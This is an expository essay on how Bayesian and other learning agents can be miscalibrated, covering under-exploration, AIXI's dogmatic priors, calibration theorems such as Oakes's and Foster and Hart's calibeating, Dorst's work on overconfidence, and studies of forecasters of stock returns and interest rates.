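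A firm that thought ahead would give B a trial. The trial lowers the expected value of that delivery by 1, but if B turns out to be good, the firm gains 5 on every later delivery. In general, if B is good with probability p and m deliveries remain after the trial, the trial is worthwhile when 5pm > 5 − 10p, which simplifies to p > 1/(m + 2). With 98 later deliveries, the threshold is 1%. A firm that gives B a 0.5% probability of being good won't try it, however carefully it plans, so it will never find out if it was wrong.

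Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how severe this problem can be for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI's prior gives some weight to every environment a computer could simulate, so realizability holds in any such environment. AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of actions it doesn't take.

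Leike and Hutter take any computable rule of behaviour, such as "always sit still", and build a "dogmatic prior" around it. This prior puts most of its weight, 1/(1 + ε), on a world that is ordinary as long as the agent follows the rule but gives it zero reward forever once it breaks the rule. The remaining weight, ε/(1 + ε), goes to the ordinary prior. Rewards run from 0 to 1.

- While the agent follows the rule, both parts of the prior give the same probability to everything it sees. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the two weights unchanged, however long the agent lives.
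- Breaking the rule can bring a reward only if the ordinary part is right, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
- The agent therefore follows the rule whenever it expects more than ε from doing so.

With ε = 0.01, an agent that expects an average reward of 0.02 from sitting still will not get up, even if getting up would bring it a reward of 1 every time.

Leike and Hutter describe such priors as unlucky or adversarial choices, and no designer would pick this one on purpose. But the firm that gives supplier B a probability of 0.5% is in the same position with a much more ordinary prior. As a remedy, Leike and Hutter mention making the agent explore more than it would by maximizing its own expected value. This is good advice for a firm choosing suppliers, where a bad delivery does little harm, but it would be disastrous in a world where one wrong step ends all reward. The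 agent can't tell from its record which kind of world it is in.

### One record, two explanations

An agent can also be wrong about alternatives because two explanations fit its experience equally well. Jin's example is a worker whose career has stalled. Either she has no ability, in which case her circumstances make no difference, or she has some ability and her circumstances exactly cancel it. Both explanations give the same forecasts for her present job but can give very different ones for a new job.

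Jin proves that a Bayesian worker with any smooth prior over ability and circumstances comes to blame her ability, because more prior probability lies close to that explanation. If ability and circumstances are the two sides of a square, having no ability is a whole edge, because it fits the record whatever the circumstances. The explanation that blames circumstances requires exact cancellation, which is a single point. After n observations, only combinations within roughly 1/√n of a perfect fit remain plausible. These form a strip along the edge with an area proportional to 1/√n, and a patch around the point with an area proportional to 1/n. With a hundred times as much data, the circumstances explanation therefore becomes about ten times less probable relative to the ability explanation.

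If her circumstances are to blame, she will forecast her present job correctly but may undervalue a move forever. This doesn't contradict the merging theorem, which concerns only the data she sees.

### Wrong models that depend on the agent's choices

When the agent's models are wrong and its choices also determine what it sees, its beliefs may settle somewhere that depends on chance, or never settle. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out all the possibilities for an agent that has two options and two models and uses Thompson sampling. Such an agent acts each time on a model drawn at random from its current beliefs. Their example is a firm learning which price to charge. The figures below are average profits in two places where such a firm might operate. Actual profits vary around them with a standard deviation of 1.

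| | High price | Low price |
|---|---|---|
| "Charge more" model | 3 | 1 |
| "Charge less" model | 1 | 2 |
| Truth in the city | 2.5 | 4 |
| Truth at the resort | 1.5 | 1.2 |

In the city, charging the price a model recommends produces earnings that support that model. The high price earns the firm 2.5, which is closer to the 3 that the "charge more" model predicts than to the other model's 1. The low price earns 4, which is closer to the other model's prediction of 2 than to the 1 that "charge more" predicts. The firm eventually becomes certain of one model, and chance in the early data determines which. If it settles on "charge more", it will keep earning 2.5, believing that the low price would earn 1 when it would earn 4.

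At the resort, charging the price a model recommends produces evidence against that model. The firm charges the high price, earns 1.5 and begins to favour the "charge less" model. It then charges the low price, earns 1.2 and begins to favour the "charge more" model again. Dai and colleagues prove that beliefs in such a case fluctuate forever. The forecasts are also always too optimistic, because whatever the firm's current probabilities are, it expects to earn at least 1.67 on average at the price it sets, but it never earns more than 1.5 on average.

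### The hot stove effect

Few agents avoid an option completely after a bad start, but they usually try it less, which is enough to skew their estimates of its value. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. An agent that overestimates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the error, while one that underestimates an option doesn't try it enough to learn that it is better than expected.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the theory to agents that reduce their sampling without stopping. In his example, a learner observes an option's payoff twice. If the option then looks better than 0, he observes it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. If the option's true mean payoff is 0 and payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, a learner who averages the payoffs he has seen ends up with an estimate of −0.14 on average. When the first two payoffs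 average 1, the ten extra ones pull the expected final average down to 1/6. When they average −1, the single extra one pulls it up only to −2/3.

Bayesian learners do better, but their forecasts are more often low than high. Denrell draws the options' true values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which is also the learners' prior. Averaged over all learners, the final forecast is exactly 0. After the first two observations, each learner expects his later forecast to equal his present one, however many more observations he plans to make. Yet 53.4% of learners end up below 0 when payoffs have a variance of 1 around the option's true value, and 57.7% do when the variance is 5, although only half of the options are worth less than 0. The average is still 0 because the low forecasts rest on fewer observations and stay closer to the prior mean, while the high ones are rarer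 but more extreme.

These forecasts are calibrated, since options forecast at −0.3 are worth −0.3 on average. The skew matters to someone who counts opinions instead of averaging them. Denrell notes that most firms could come to think poorly of a university's graduates without being prejudiced, because firms with a bad first impression hire few of them afterwards.

If the learners' prior is wrong, sampling less does more harm. In the case with a payoff variance of 5, if the prior has the right spread but its mean is 1 too low, the formula for the normal model puts the forecast 0.29 too low for an option with 12 observations and 0.63 too low for one that the learner gave up on after three. If the prior mean is 1 too high, the errors are the same size in the other direction, but fewer options look bad enough for the learner to give up on them. Optimists therefore collect more of the evidence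 that would correct them, and Leike and Hutter list optimism among the possible remedies for AIXI.

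## Can the agent correct its own forecasts from its track record?

An agent could use a record of its past forecasts and their outcomes to correct its next forecast. If the projects it forecast at 8 have brought 5 on average, it could say 5 the next time it would have said 8. People who rely on someone else's forecasts can easily do this. If it rains on only 20% of the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance, his listeners can read "30%" as "20%", because his forecast is one more piece of evidence for them. This correction is harder to justify when a Bayesian agent applies it to its own forecasts.

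### Two expected values for one project

In the 1970s, Morris and Harrison tried to derive the correction from probability theory. In their approach, the agent treats the projects it was inclined to forecast at 8 as exchangeable, meaning its probabilities don't depend on the order in which good and bad ones occur. If many of them have averaged 5, it should expect about 5 from the next.

Dawid objected that the agent then has two expected values for the same project. An agent that acted on both would be certain to lose. It might bet on "good" at 0.8, which matches the forecast of 8, and against it at 0.5, with a stake of 1 each time. If A is 1 when the project is good and 0 when it isn't, the agent's return is (A − 0.8) + (0.5 − A) = −0.3 either way.

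An agent that gets feedback has already seen its track record when it forecasts 8, so it can't look at the record afterwards and revise the forecast to 5. Its forecast is E_P[U | X], where X includes every earlier forecast and outcome, so conditioning on the record again gives 8 again. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) notes that a poor record can be evidence about what will happen next, but can never lead a Bayesian to change its method of inference.

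When an agent makes many forecasts before seeing any results, it can coherently correct them from its track record. Suppose it values 100 projects from one laboratory on the same day, where a good project is worth 10 and a bad one nothing. It thinks there is a 60% chance that all of them are good and a 40% chance that only half are, so it forecasts 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 for each. If the first ten results include a bad project, it lowers its forecasts for the other 90 to 5 by conditioning on the evidence. An agent that saw each result before making the next forecast, like the buyer who tries his machines one at a time, would have corrected itself too early to build up a long record of forecasts of 8 and results averaging 5.

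Harrison applied similar reasoning to general knowledge. If one person guesses two seemingly unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, an error in one guess is evidence about the other. He concluded that people who doubt their own calibration should never treat two such quantities as independent. As Pratt's argument about medians showed, this advice doesn't apply to forecasts with feedback, where a coherent forecaster has to treat his successes and failures as independent.

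Dawid's charge of incoherence applies to an agent that keeps its prior, P, while announcing other numbers. The recalibrated numbers can be coherent on their own. Any rule that turns each possible record into a forecast of the next outcome also defines a prior, because multiplying the forecasts together gives a probability for every sequence of outcomes. An agent that always bet at its recalibrated figures would therefore behave like a Bayesian with a different prior, P′. Recalibrating amounts to replacing P with P′, even though under P the track record gives no reason to do so. The change may well be an improvement, but the agent is just as certain of its own calibration under P′ as it was under P.

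### Learning a bias that the prior allows for

The agent can avoid the swap if its prior allows for bias from the start. It gives weights w_1, w_2, … to several priors P_1, P_2, …. This "prior over priors" is itself a single prior, P = w_1 P_1 + w_2 P_2 + …, so the agent learns its bias by ordinary conditioning, as in Senn's hierarchical model of drugs from one chemical class.

Suppose 20% of projects are good, but an agent is 99% sure that the share is 50% and gives the true share a probability of only 1%. After about 24 projects, it will typically consider the two shares equally likely. After 100 projects, 20 of them good, the odds in favour of 20% are over 2 million to 1, and the agent correctly forecasts 5 for a project that passes the test.

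Now suppose that half of the projects are good, but the test is right only 60% of the time. Both of the agent's hypotheses assume the test is right 80% of the time, so a wrong result counts equally against both. The agent becomes more and more certain that half of the projects are good, and it keeps forecasting 8 for projects that pass, though they are worth 6 on average. It could learn the test's reliability if it also had a prior over that reliability, but it might still not notice if the test got worse over time.

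The same limit applies to options that the agent chooses because they look best. These tend to turn out worse than expected, but the disappointment fades as the agent learns the real spread of values and the real noise, provided its hypotheses include them. If its hypotheses leave out some rare kind of error, a wide search will keep finding options whose estimates contain that error.

### Oakes's proof

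Oakes's theorem that no prior is calibrated on every sequence still applies when extra layers are added. A short proof uses the weather described earlier, in which it snows exactly when the forecast is below ½. In the proof, 1 stands for a snowy day and 0 for a dry one.

- On every day with a forecast below ½, the outcome is 1, which is more than ½ above the forecast.
- On every other day, the outcome is 0, which is at least ½ below the forecast.
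- At least one of these two groups of days goes on forever, and the average error in that group is always at least ½.

A calibrated forecaster's average error would go to zero over any infinite group of forecasts. The proof also covers every rule for recalibrating, because the forecast can depend on the whole record in any way. In Oakes's version, the weather is partly random. For example, after a forecast of 30%, it rains with probability 80%.

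Even a forecaster who knew the rule behind the weather would fail, because whatever probability he announced, the outcome (0% or 100%) would differ from it by at least 50 percentage points. A second forecaster could predict the same weather perfectly. If the first forecaster is a computer program, the second can run a copy of it, apply the rule to its forecast, and correctly announce 100% or 0% every day.

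In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, Dawid (1985) asked which forecasts suit the sequence that actually occurs, instead of looking for a prior that suits every sequence. He required the forecasts to be calibrated on every set of days that a computer program could pick out in advance. He proved that any two forecasters who meet this criterion must agree in the long run, and he regarded the values they agree on as the correct probabilities for that sequence, given the information they use. The criterion doesn't provide a way to produce such forecasts.

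### Forecasting partly at random

Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), found a method that is calibrated whatever outcomes occur, but it requires the forecaster to choose forecasts partly at random. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it came out seven years after the first technical report.

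Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple version. Suppose the forecaster uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each one, he tracks a gap, which is the number of rainy days that followed it minus the number it predicted. If it rained on 43 of the 100 days with a forecast of 40%, the gap for 40% is +3. If it rained on 44 of the 100 days with a forecast of 50%, the gap for 50% is −6.

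1. If some forecast has a gap of zero, he uses it.
2. Otherwise, he finds two neighbouring forecasts, the lower with a positive gap and the higher with a negative one. Such a pair must exist, because the gap at 0% can't be negative and the gap at 100% can't be positive.
3. He picks one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps. Here, he says 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3.

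Rain would widen the gap at 40% and narrow the one at 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite. The forecaster tries to keep the sum of the squared gaps small. If the forecast is c and the outcome is a (1 for rain, 0 for a dry day), that sum changes by 2G(a − c) + (a − c)², where G is the gap at c. The second term never exceeds 1. If he says 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3, the first term averages 2 × (2/3 × 3 × 0.6 − 1/3 × 6 × 0.5) = 0.4 when it rains, and also 0.4 when it stays dry. If he were certain to say 40%, the first term would be 3.6 when it rains. With a finer grid of forecasts, the average increase is smaller, and the long-run calibration error approaches zero.

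Drawing the forecast at random escapes Oakes's argument because the weather in his proof depends on which side of ½ the forecast falls. In the usual setting, which Gupta and Ramdas (2022) describe in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, an opponent sees everything the forecaster does except his random draws. The opponent would choose rain if the draw were 40% and a dry day if it were 50%, but he has to choose before the draw. Belot notes that randomizing makes no difference if the weather can respond to the number the forecaster announces.

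The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. Hart proves that some strategy keeps the expected calibration error to at most 1/N after N³ days. That means 1,000 days for an error of 10 percentage points, but a million days, or about 2,700 years, for an error of one point.

The forecaster also gives up coherence, because a number drawn at random isn't his expected value for anything. *Experts Don't Cheat* adds that the noise makes his predictions less accurate. Worse, the method ignores whatever he knows about the weather. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because it only repairs the past record.

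### Recalibrating without losing expertise

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, show that a forecaster can repair his record and still use what he knows. They start from the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. It is the sum of two parts:

- The calibration score, K, is the average squared distance between each forecast and the frequency that followed it.
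- The refinement score, R, is the average variance of the outcomes among cases with the same forecast. It is low if the forecaster sorts cases into groups that turn out alike, whatever numbers he attaches to the groups.

The table applies this to the original project example, where the agent thinks half of all projects are good but only 20% actually are.

| Probability that a project is good | K | R | Brier score |
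|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: 0.8 after a pass, 0.2 after a fail | 0.042 | 0.118 | 0.160 |
| 0.2 for every project | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Corrected: 0.5 after a pass, 0.059 after a fail | 0 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

The agent is miscalibrated but has a useful test, and it gets the same score as a perfectly calibrated forecaster who ignores the test. Correcting the agent's forecasts removes K and leaves R unchanged.

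This correction is easy in hindsight, but Foster and Hart prove that it also works as the forecasts are made. The agent replaces each new forecast with the average outcome so far among cases with the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least K, the original forecaster's calibration score, even if an opponent picks the outcomes. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating".

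Learning the averages adds little error. Compared with corrections made in hindsight, the nth case in a group adds at most 1/n to the total squared error. Over 1,000 cases, the total is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5, which is 0.0075 per case. A coherent agent expects no benefit from the correction, since it already expects K to go to zero. But even by its own prior it has little to lose, as long as it rounds its forecasts so that each group is large. The correction therefore gives a designer who doubts the agent's prior some protection against errors in it, with little loss of accuracy.

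The running averages can themselves be miscalibrated, because two groups may have the same corrected forecast at different times. Foster and Hart therefore also give a randomized version that is calibrated.

A lower Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions, because each decision has its own penalty for acting on a wrong forecast. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) extends the theory to all bounded proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster minimizes his expected penalty by giving the true probabilities. Calibration under the Brier score implies calibration under all these rules, but calibeating under the Brier score doesn't imply calibeating under the others. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom calibeats the other under the Brier score but not under another proper rule. This can happen because one way of sorting cases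 can be better for some decisions and worse for others.

The remedy, "complete calibeating", keeps a separate record for each combination of original and corrected forecast. It works for every bounded proper scoring rule. The simple running average works for every rule whose penalties change gradually with the forecast.

### When outcomes respond to the forecast

Published forecasts can create something similar to Oakes's seemingly contrived weather. Suppose a traffic service forecasts whether a road will be jammed. Drivers take the road if the forecast is below 50% and avoid it otherwise, so the road is jammed exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Randomizing the forecast doesn't help here, because drivers hear the final number.

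Foster and Hart's 2021 paper handles such cases with "continuous calibration". The checker blends the records of nearby forecasts, such as 49% and 50%, using weights that change smoothly, instead of keeping a separate record for each. A forecaster can then guarantee calibration without randomness, even if the outcomes respond to his forecasts. On the road, his forecasts can hover just above and just below 50%, and the blended record shows jams about half the time. The forecasts are calibrated in this sense, but they don't help the drivers, who still take the road when it is jammed and avoid it when it is clear.

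*Logical Induction* (2016) applies the same idea to a reasoner that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if it is true. The central requirement is that no trader running a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If only half of the statements priced near 70 cents turned out true, a trader could keep profiting by selling shares in them, so the prices have to adjust.

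Oakes's problem arises again for a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Allowing only traders whose orders change continuously with the price solves it. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle at that price.

This reasoner's probabilities become fully consistent only in the limit, so it isn't Bayesian. Its calibration is also weaker than one might hope. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the average error is sure to keep returning to near zero, but the proof that it stays there requires suitable feedback.

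Kusum proves a stronger result for a predictor that is close to Bayesian. Like Hutter's, it is a mixture of hypotheses weighted by simplicity, but these hypotheses can consult a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. The mixture therefore contains hypotheses about the predictor's own bias, such as "whenever the predictor's forecast is about 70%, the real chance is slightly lower".

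If the forecasts near 70% stayed too high, that hypothesis's lead over the predictor in total logarithmic score would grow without limit. But, as with Hutter's mixture, the lead can't exceed about ln(1/w), where w is the hypothesis's weight. For a weight of 2⁻²⁰, Kusum's inequality limits the average error over 10,000 forecasts near 70% to about 7.5 percentage points on any sequence. This doesn't contradict Oakes, because the result concerns blended records.

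This prior over priors accounts for every bias a program could describe. But nobody can run it, because a computer can only approximate the oracle, and we can never tell how close the approximation is.

### Forecasts for the option the agent chooses

Calibration can remove the optimizer's curse entirely when the same few facts determine the value of every option. Suppose the concert organizer from the previous section has a calibrated rain forecast and any number of plans, each with a known payoff on wet and dry days. Whenever the forecast is 30%, he picks the same plan, the one with the highest expected value at that forecast. It rains on 30% of those days, so on average the plan earns what he expected. Foster and Hart's 2026 paper proves the related result that calibration is equivalent to having no regret, meaning that among days with the same forecast, he couldn't have done better by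 always using some other plan.

This stops being practical when each option has its own uncertain value. Ten projects that can each be good or bad have 1,024 possible combinations, and a forecast would have to give each one a probability. Hardly any forecast would come up twice, so the agent would have almost no track record to check.

The agent can instead apply calibeating only to the options it chose, recording their forecasts and outcomes. For the agent that expects values to vary twice as much as they do, the options it picks after forecasting 2 bring 1.25 on average, and its running average of their outcomes will converge on that figure. The guarantee covers any outcomes, so it still holds when the agent selects options for their high forecasts. But if the agent goes from comparing ten options to a million, its highest forecasts will usually be far above any in its record.

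If the agent marks its forecasts of 8 down to 5 and chooses by the corrected figures, it will prefer projects forecast at 7, which it has never tried and which may also disappoint it. Meanwhile, it never tries the options it undervalues, so it never learns that those forecasts are too low.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, address both problems. Their agent repeatedly chooses an option, estimates its reward and then receives the reward, which is between 0 and 1. The first requirement is that the agent's estimates must not stay above its rewards on average in the long run. This rules out lasting disappointment with the options it chooses, measured by the rewards it actually receives.

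An agent could meet that requirement by always estimating 0, so there is a second requirement. Each hypothesis recommends an option and predicts a reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent has to follow its recommendation again and again. The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards it gets when following the recommendation fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

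In the supplier example, the firm gave B a 0.5% chance of being good and so never tried it. Suppose B's deliveries really are worth 10, a reward of 1 on this scale, and one hypothesis recommends B and predicts 1. The firm must test this hypothesis repeatedly, and the rewards never fall short of the prediction, so the firm eventually has to raise its estimate to 1. Since it can't keep overestimating, it must then earn 1 on average, which it can do only by buying from B almost every time.

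Oesterheld and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a choice between two options. The first gives a reward of 0 if the agent takes it, but would have given 1 if the agent had rejected it. The second always gives ½. A hypothesis that recommends the second option and predicts a reward of ½ is never wrong, so the agent learns to choose that option and to estimate its reward correctly.

The agent uses no Bayesian prior, and it runs its tests even when it expects them to leave it worse off. These tests carry the same risk as the extra exploration that Leike and Hutter suggest for AIXI. The guarantee also covers only long-run averages, so the agent can still make a large overestimate on any single choice.

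## Does a record of wrong forecasts show that the agent reasons badly?

An agent that updates by the wrong rule will usually make bad forecasts, but an agent that updates perfectly from a poor prior may make them too. An observer who sees only forecasts and outcomes can't tell the two apart without further assumptions.

### Wrong or overconfident?

Psychologists often treat miscalibration as a sign of irrationality. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) asks when that inference is sound. He showed 200 Americans 20 pairs of large US cities each and asked them which city in each pair had more people and how confident they were, from 50% to 100%. On the hard questions, their average confidence was 75%, but only 45% of their answers were right.

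Dorst counted a question as hard if fewer than 75% of the answers to it were right, so he sorted the questions by their results. On the easy questions, people were underconfident. Their average confidence was 85%, but 92% of their answers were right. Over the whole test, average confidence was 80% and 68% of answers were right. Sorting therefore accounts for much of the 30-point gap on the hard questions, but a 12-point gap remains when all the questions are counted.

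Dorst defines overconfidence as being more confident than one's evidence warrants, regardless of how things turn out. He thinks even someone who allows any prior can accept this definition. The warranted confidence is then whatever the person would reach by updating their own prior correctly. By that standard, a Bayesian agent that calculates correctly is never overconfident, whatever its record. A poor record can only be evidence that it miscalculated, unless the observer also thinks some priors are unreasonable.

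### When a poor score is evidence of overconfidence

Suppose an observer collects all the answers that someone gave with 80% confidence. Write R for the average confidence that the person's evidence warranted in those answers. If R is 80%, the person was right to be so confident, and if R is 60%, they were overconfident. The observer can't see R but can count the correct answers. Dorst shows that this count is good evidence about R if the observer's own probabilities meet two conditions:

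- **Deference:** if the observer learned that R was x, he would give each answer a probability of x of being right.
- **Independence:** once he knew R, learning that some of the answers were right or wrong wouldn't change his probability for the others.

Given R = x, the answers behave like tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x. The probability that exactly k of n answers are right is proportional to x^k (1 − x)^(n−k), and Bayes' rule then gives the probabilities for R given k.

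Dorst's example has fifty such answers, and the observer initially considers every whole percentage from 60% to 99% equally likely for R. Dorst calls the person substantially overconfident if R is below 75%, which has a starting probability of 37.5%. If 70% of the answers are right, that probability rises to 78%.

Deference fails when the observer knows something that the person doesn't. Dorst imagines a student, Georgie, whose teacher gave her an outdated geography textbook. Georgie's confidence may be just what her evidence warrants, but anyone who knows about the textbook will expect her to do badly. Suppose that such knowledge lowers the observer's probability for each answer by 10 points, whatever R is. The observer then expects someone with an R of 80% to get 70% right. A score of 70%, which counted against the person before, now counts in their favour, lowering the probability of substantial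 overconfidence from 37.5% to 22% and raising the probability that R is between 75% and 85% from 27.5% to 61%.

Independence can fail even when the observer knows nothing extra. In another of Dorst's cases, an urn contains 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone is about to draw one coin and toss it ten times. You should be 60% confident that any given toss will land heads. But all ten tosses will land the same way, so either 100% or 0% of them will be heads, and you are certain to be miscalibrated. The ten forecasts all depend on one unknown, the type of coin. If all ten tosses land tails, an observer who wrongly treated them as independent would think you had given that outcome a probability of about 1 in 10,000, when you had actually given it 40%.

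Deference is the more contentious condition. Dorst leaves open whether his inference works if two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. That situation arises when a Bayesian observer's prior differs from the agent's.

### Tests that turn out to be hard

Researchers who run a calibration study nearly always learn the hit rate, which is the share of all answers that were right. Dorst argues that a low hit rate isn't itself evidence of overconfidence. When a test asks people to choose between cities, the hit rate depends on which city they pick, and overconfident people would usually pick the same city if they had the right amount of confidence. But a low hit rate undermines Deference, because if most answers on a test were wrong, even the well-founded ones were less likely to be right than the evidence suggested.

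Dorst simulated an ideal forecaster, Bianca, who can read a coin's exact probability of heads from its markings and always sets her confidence equal to it. The coins' probabilities range from 50% to 100%. Over all the simulated tests, Bianca is perfectly calibrated. But on tests where only 60% of the coins land heads, her average confidence is 72.7%, and on tests where 90% do, it is 77%. A test with few heads usually contains more coins with a low probability of heads, which Bianca notices, and more tails by chance, which she can't foresee. She therefore looks overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have often cited it as evidence of irrationality.

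The real participants showed a stronger hard-easy effect than Bianca, the simulated agent. Adding random errors to her stated confidence brought the simulation closer to the data, but only 183 of 8 million simulated tests had a hit rate of 51.5% or less, while the real hit rate on the hard questions was 45%. Dorst also tried a version without Independence, in which the quality of the evidence varies from test to test, so that someone whose evidence is misleading about one pair of cities is likely to be misled about others. This version fits the results well. He had built it before running the test, but he didn't realize that it suited the test until he had seen the data, so he warns readers to discount the fit. The simulations make it hard to infer irrationality from the hard-easy effect alone, but they are much weaker evidence that the participants were rational.

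### A thousand forecasts and one growth rate

Shared uncertainty can make a record of value forecasts look far worse than it is. Suppose an agent values 1,000 projects, each worth 1 for every percentage point that the same market grows. The agent's prior for the growth rate is a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so it forecasts 5 for every project. The market then grows by 2%. All 1,000 forecasts are too high by 3, and the agent receives 2,000 instead of the 5,000 it expected.

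The agent's 1,000 overestimates in a row all repeat one error, about growth. Their probability would be 1 in 2^1000 only if the errors were independent and each forecast were as likely to be too low as too high. The growth rate was 1.5 standard deviations from the agent's mean, and the agent's own prior gave a 13% chance of a miss at least that large in either direction.

Real projects also have their own good and bad luck. If the shared growth rate has a standard deviation of s and each project's own luck adds independent noise with a standard deviation of τ, the average error over n projects has a variance of

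s² + τ²/n.

Only the second term shrinks as the number of projects grows. With s = 2 and τ = 4, the average error over 1,000 projects has a standard deviation of 2.004, so a miss of 3 is still only about 1.5 standard deviations. An observer who knew that each forecast's error had a total variance of 20 but assumed the errors were independent would calculate a standard deviation of 0.14 and put the miss at 21 standard deviations. In this example, projects from one year, however many there are, provide no more evidence than five independent forecasts.

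The observer would learn much more from more years of data. Suppose the agent treats growth in different years as independent draws from its prior, and growth averages 2% over ten years. That average is 4.7 standard deviations from 5%. The agent's own prior gave a probability of about 2 in a million to an average at least that far from 5%, so the result is strong evidence against the prior. The observer should also ask how the projects got into the record, because if the agent chose them for their high forecasts, the optimizer's curse may have added to the errors.

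### Returns that look predictable in hindsight

The agent in the last example forecast all 1,000 projects before seeing any results, but an agent that gets feedback expects no pattern in its errors. Economists who find patterns in stock returns have therefore often concluded that investors are irrational. Lewellen and Shanken show in *Learning, Asset-Pricing Tests, and Market Efficiency* (2002) that perfectly Bayesian investors can produce such patterns.

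In their basic model, a stock pays a dividend each year, drawn from a bell curve with a fixed mean. The investors don't know the mean and start with a flat prior over all possible values, so their best estimate is the average dividend so far. If they don't mind risk, the price is that average divided by the interest rate. Suppose the interest rate is 5% and the true mean is 0.05, which makes the stock worth 1. If the first 19 dividends happen to average 0.06, the price is 1.20. The next dividend will be 0.05 on average, which lowers the expected price to 1.19, and the price will tend to keep falling towards 1.

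A researcher who looks back over a long record will find that high prices came before low returns. The investors couldn't have used this pattern, because they didn't know that 0.06 was too high. As far as they could tell, the true mean was just as likely to be above 0.06 as below it.

The effect can be large. Lewellen and Shanken ran 2,500 simulations of 15 stocks with the same true average dividend. In each simulation, they applied a standard test of whether high-priced stocks later earn less than their risk would justify. The average t-statistic, which measures how clearly a pattern stands out from the noise, was −3.75. Researchers usually take a value below about −2 as evidence that the pattern is real.

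But hindsight doesn't explain everything. Lewellen and Shanken describe a rule that anyone could follow at the time: hold the stock if past dividends average no more than a fixed cutoff, and otherwise hold the safe asset. Whatever the true mean is, this rule beats the safe asset on average over repeated histories. With a cutoff of 0.05, 25 years of dividends with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the same interest rate and true mean as before, its profit over the next year averages about 0.014 more than the safe asset's. Yet the investors expect no extra profit from the rule, whatever dividends they have seen.

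Lewellen and Shanken explain the puzzle by pointing out that the researcher and the investor average over different things. The researcher fixes the true mean and averages over many possible histories, while an investor has one history and averages over the possible means. The flat prior also matters, because it spreads probability over an infinite range and so can't add up to one. With an ordinary prior, the rule's profit would have to average zero over the possible means, so it couldn't be positive for all of them.

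In a more realistic version, dividend growth changes from time to time. Investors who expect larger changes than occur react too strongly to recent dividends, so returns tend to reverse. If they expect smaller changes, they react too weakly, and returns can show trends. Priors that are too wide or too narrow have the same effects in the normal model.

Lewellen and Shanken conclude that testing whether investors are rational may require an assumption about the investors' initial beliefs. They don't claim that learning explains the patterns in real stock returns.

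### Seventy years of learning about interest rates

Learning from feedback can be so slow that a poor prior spoils forecasts for decades. In *Learning About the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) studied professional forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills from 1981 to 2019. The forecasters followed the news constantly and knew past rates exactly, but their forecasts for four quarters ahead were on average 0.7 percentage points too high. Their errors also tended to persist, and their revisions were usually too small.

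Farmer and colleagues built a Bayesian forecaster that starts learning in 1951. It treats the interest rate as the sum of a permanent level that drifts and temporary deviations that fade. It has to learn from the data how fast the deviations fade and how much of each new shock is permanent. At the start, it expects deviations to lose about a quarter of their size every three months and only about 9% of the variance of shocks to be permanent.

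| | Professional forecasters | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate, four quarters ahead (percentage points) | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Share of a one-quarter error that carries over to the next | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Further rise needed after raising a three-quarter forecast by 1 point | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Rise in the actual rate when the four-quarter forecast is 1 point higher | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The model's prior was reasonable in 1951. The United States had been on a gold or silver standard for most of its history, and the yield on long-term British government bonds had not risen above 6% since 1727. Interest rates then rose for about three decades and fell for almost four. The model kept forecasting that rates would return to roughly their recent average, so its forecasts were too high for most of the fall.

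The forecaster learns slowly because most quarterly movements are temporary and contain little information about the permanent level. Even a change that lasts is ambiguous, because it could mean either that temporary deviations fade more slowly than the forecaster thought or that more of the shocks are permanent. In simulations, forecasters who initially underestimated both the persistence of temporary deviations and the share of permanent shocks were still well short of the true values after almost 70 years.

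All the forecasters in the same simulations updated correctly, but the pattern of their errors depended heavily on their priors. When the initial beliefs understated how long changes last, an average of 16% of the error in a one-quarter forecast carried over to the next. When they overstated it, the figure was −34%, meaning that errors tended to reverse. When they were centred on the truth, it was 1%.

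The match in the table is weaker evidence about the real forecasters than it looks. Farmer and colleagues searched for the initial beliefs that best reproduced the real errors, so a fairly close fit is unsurprising. The fit is looser for the US Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of economic growth. The office's forecasts for two years ahead were too high by 0.27 percentage points on average, while the model's were too high by 1.65. The study shows that a Bayesian with a defensible prior could have made errors much like the professionals', but not that the professionals were Bayesians.

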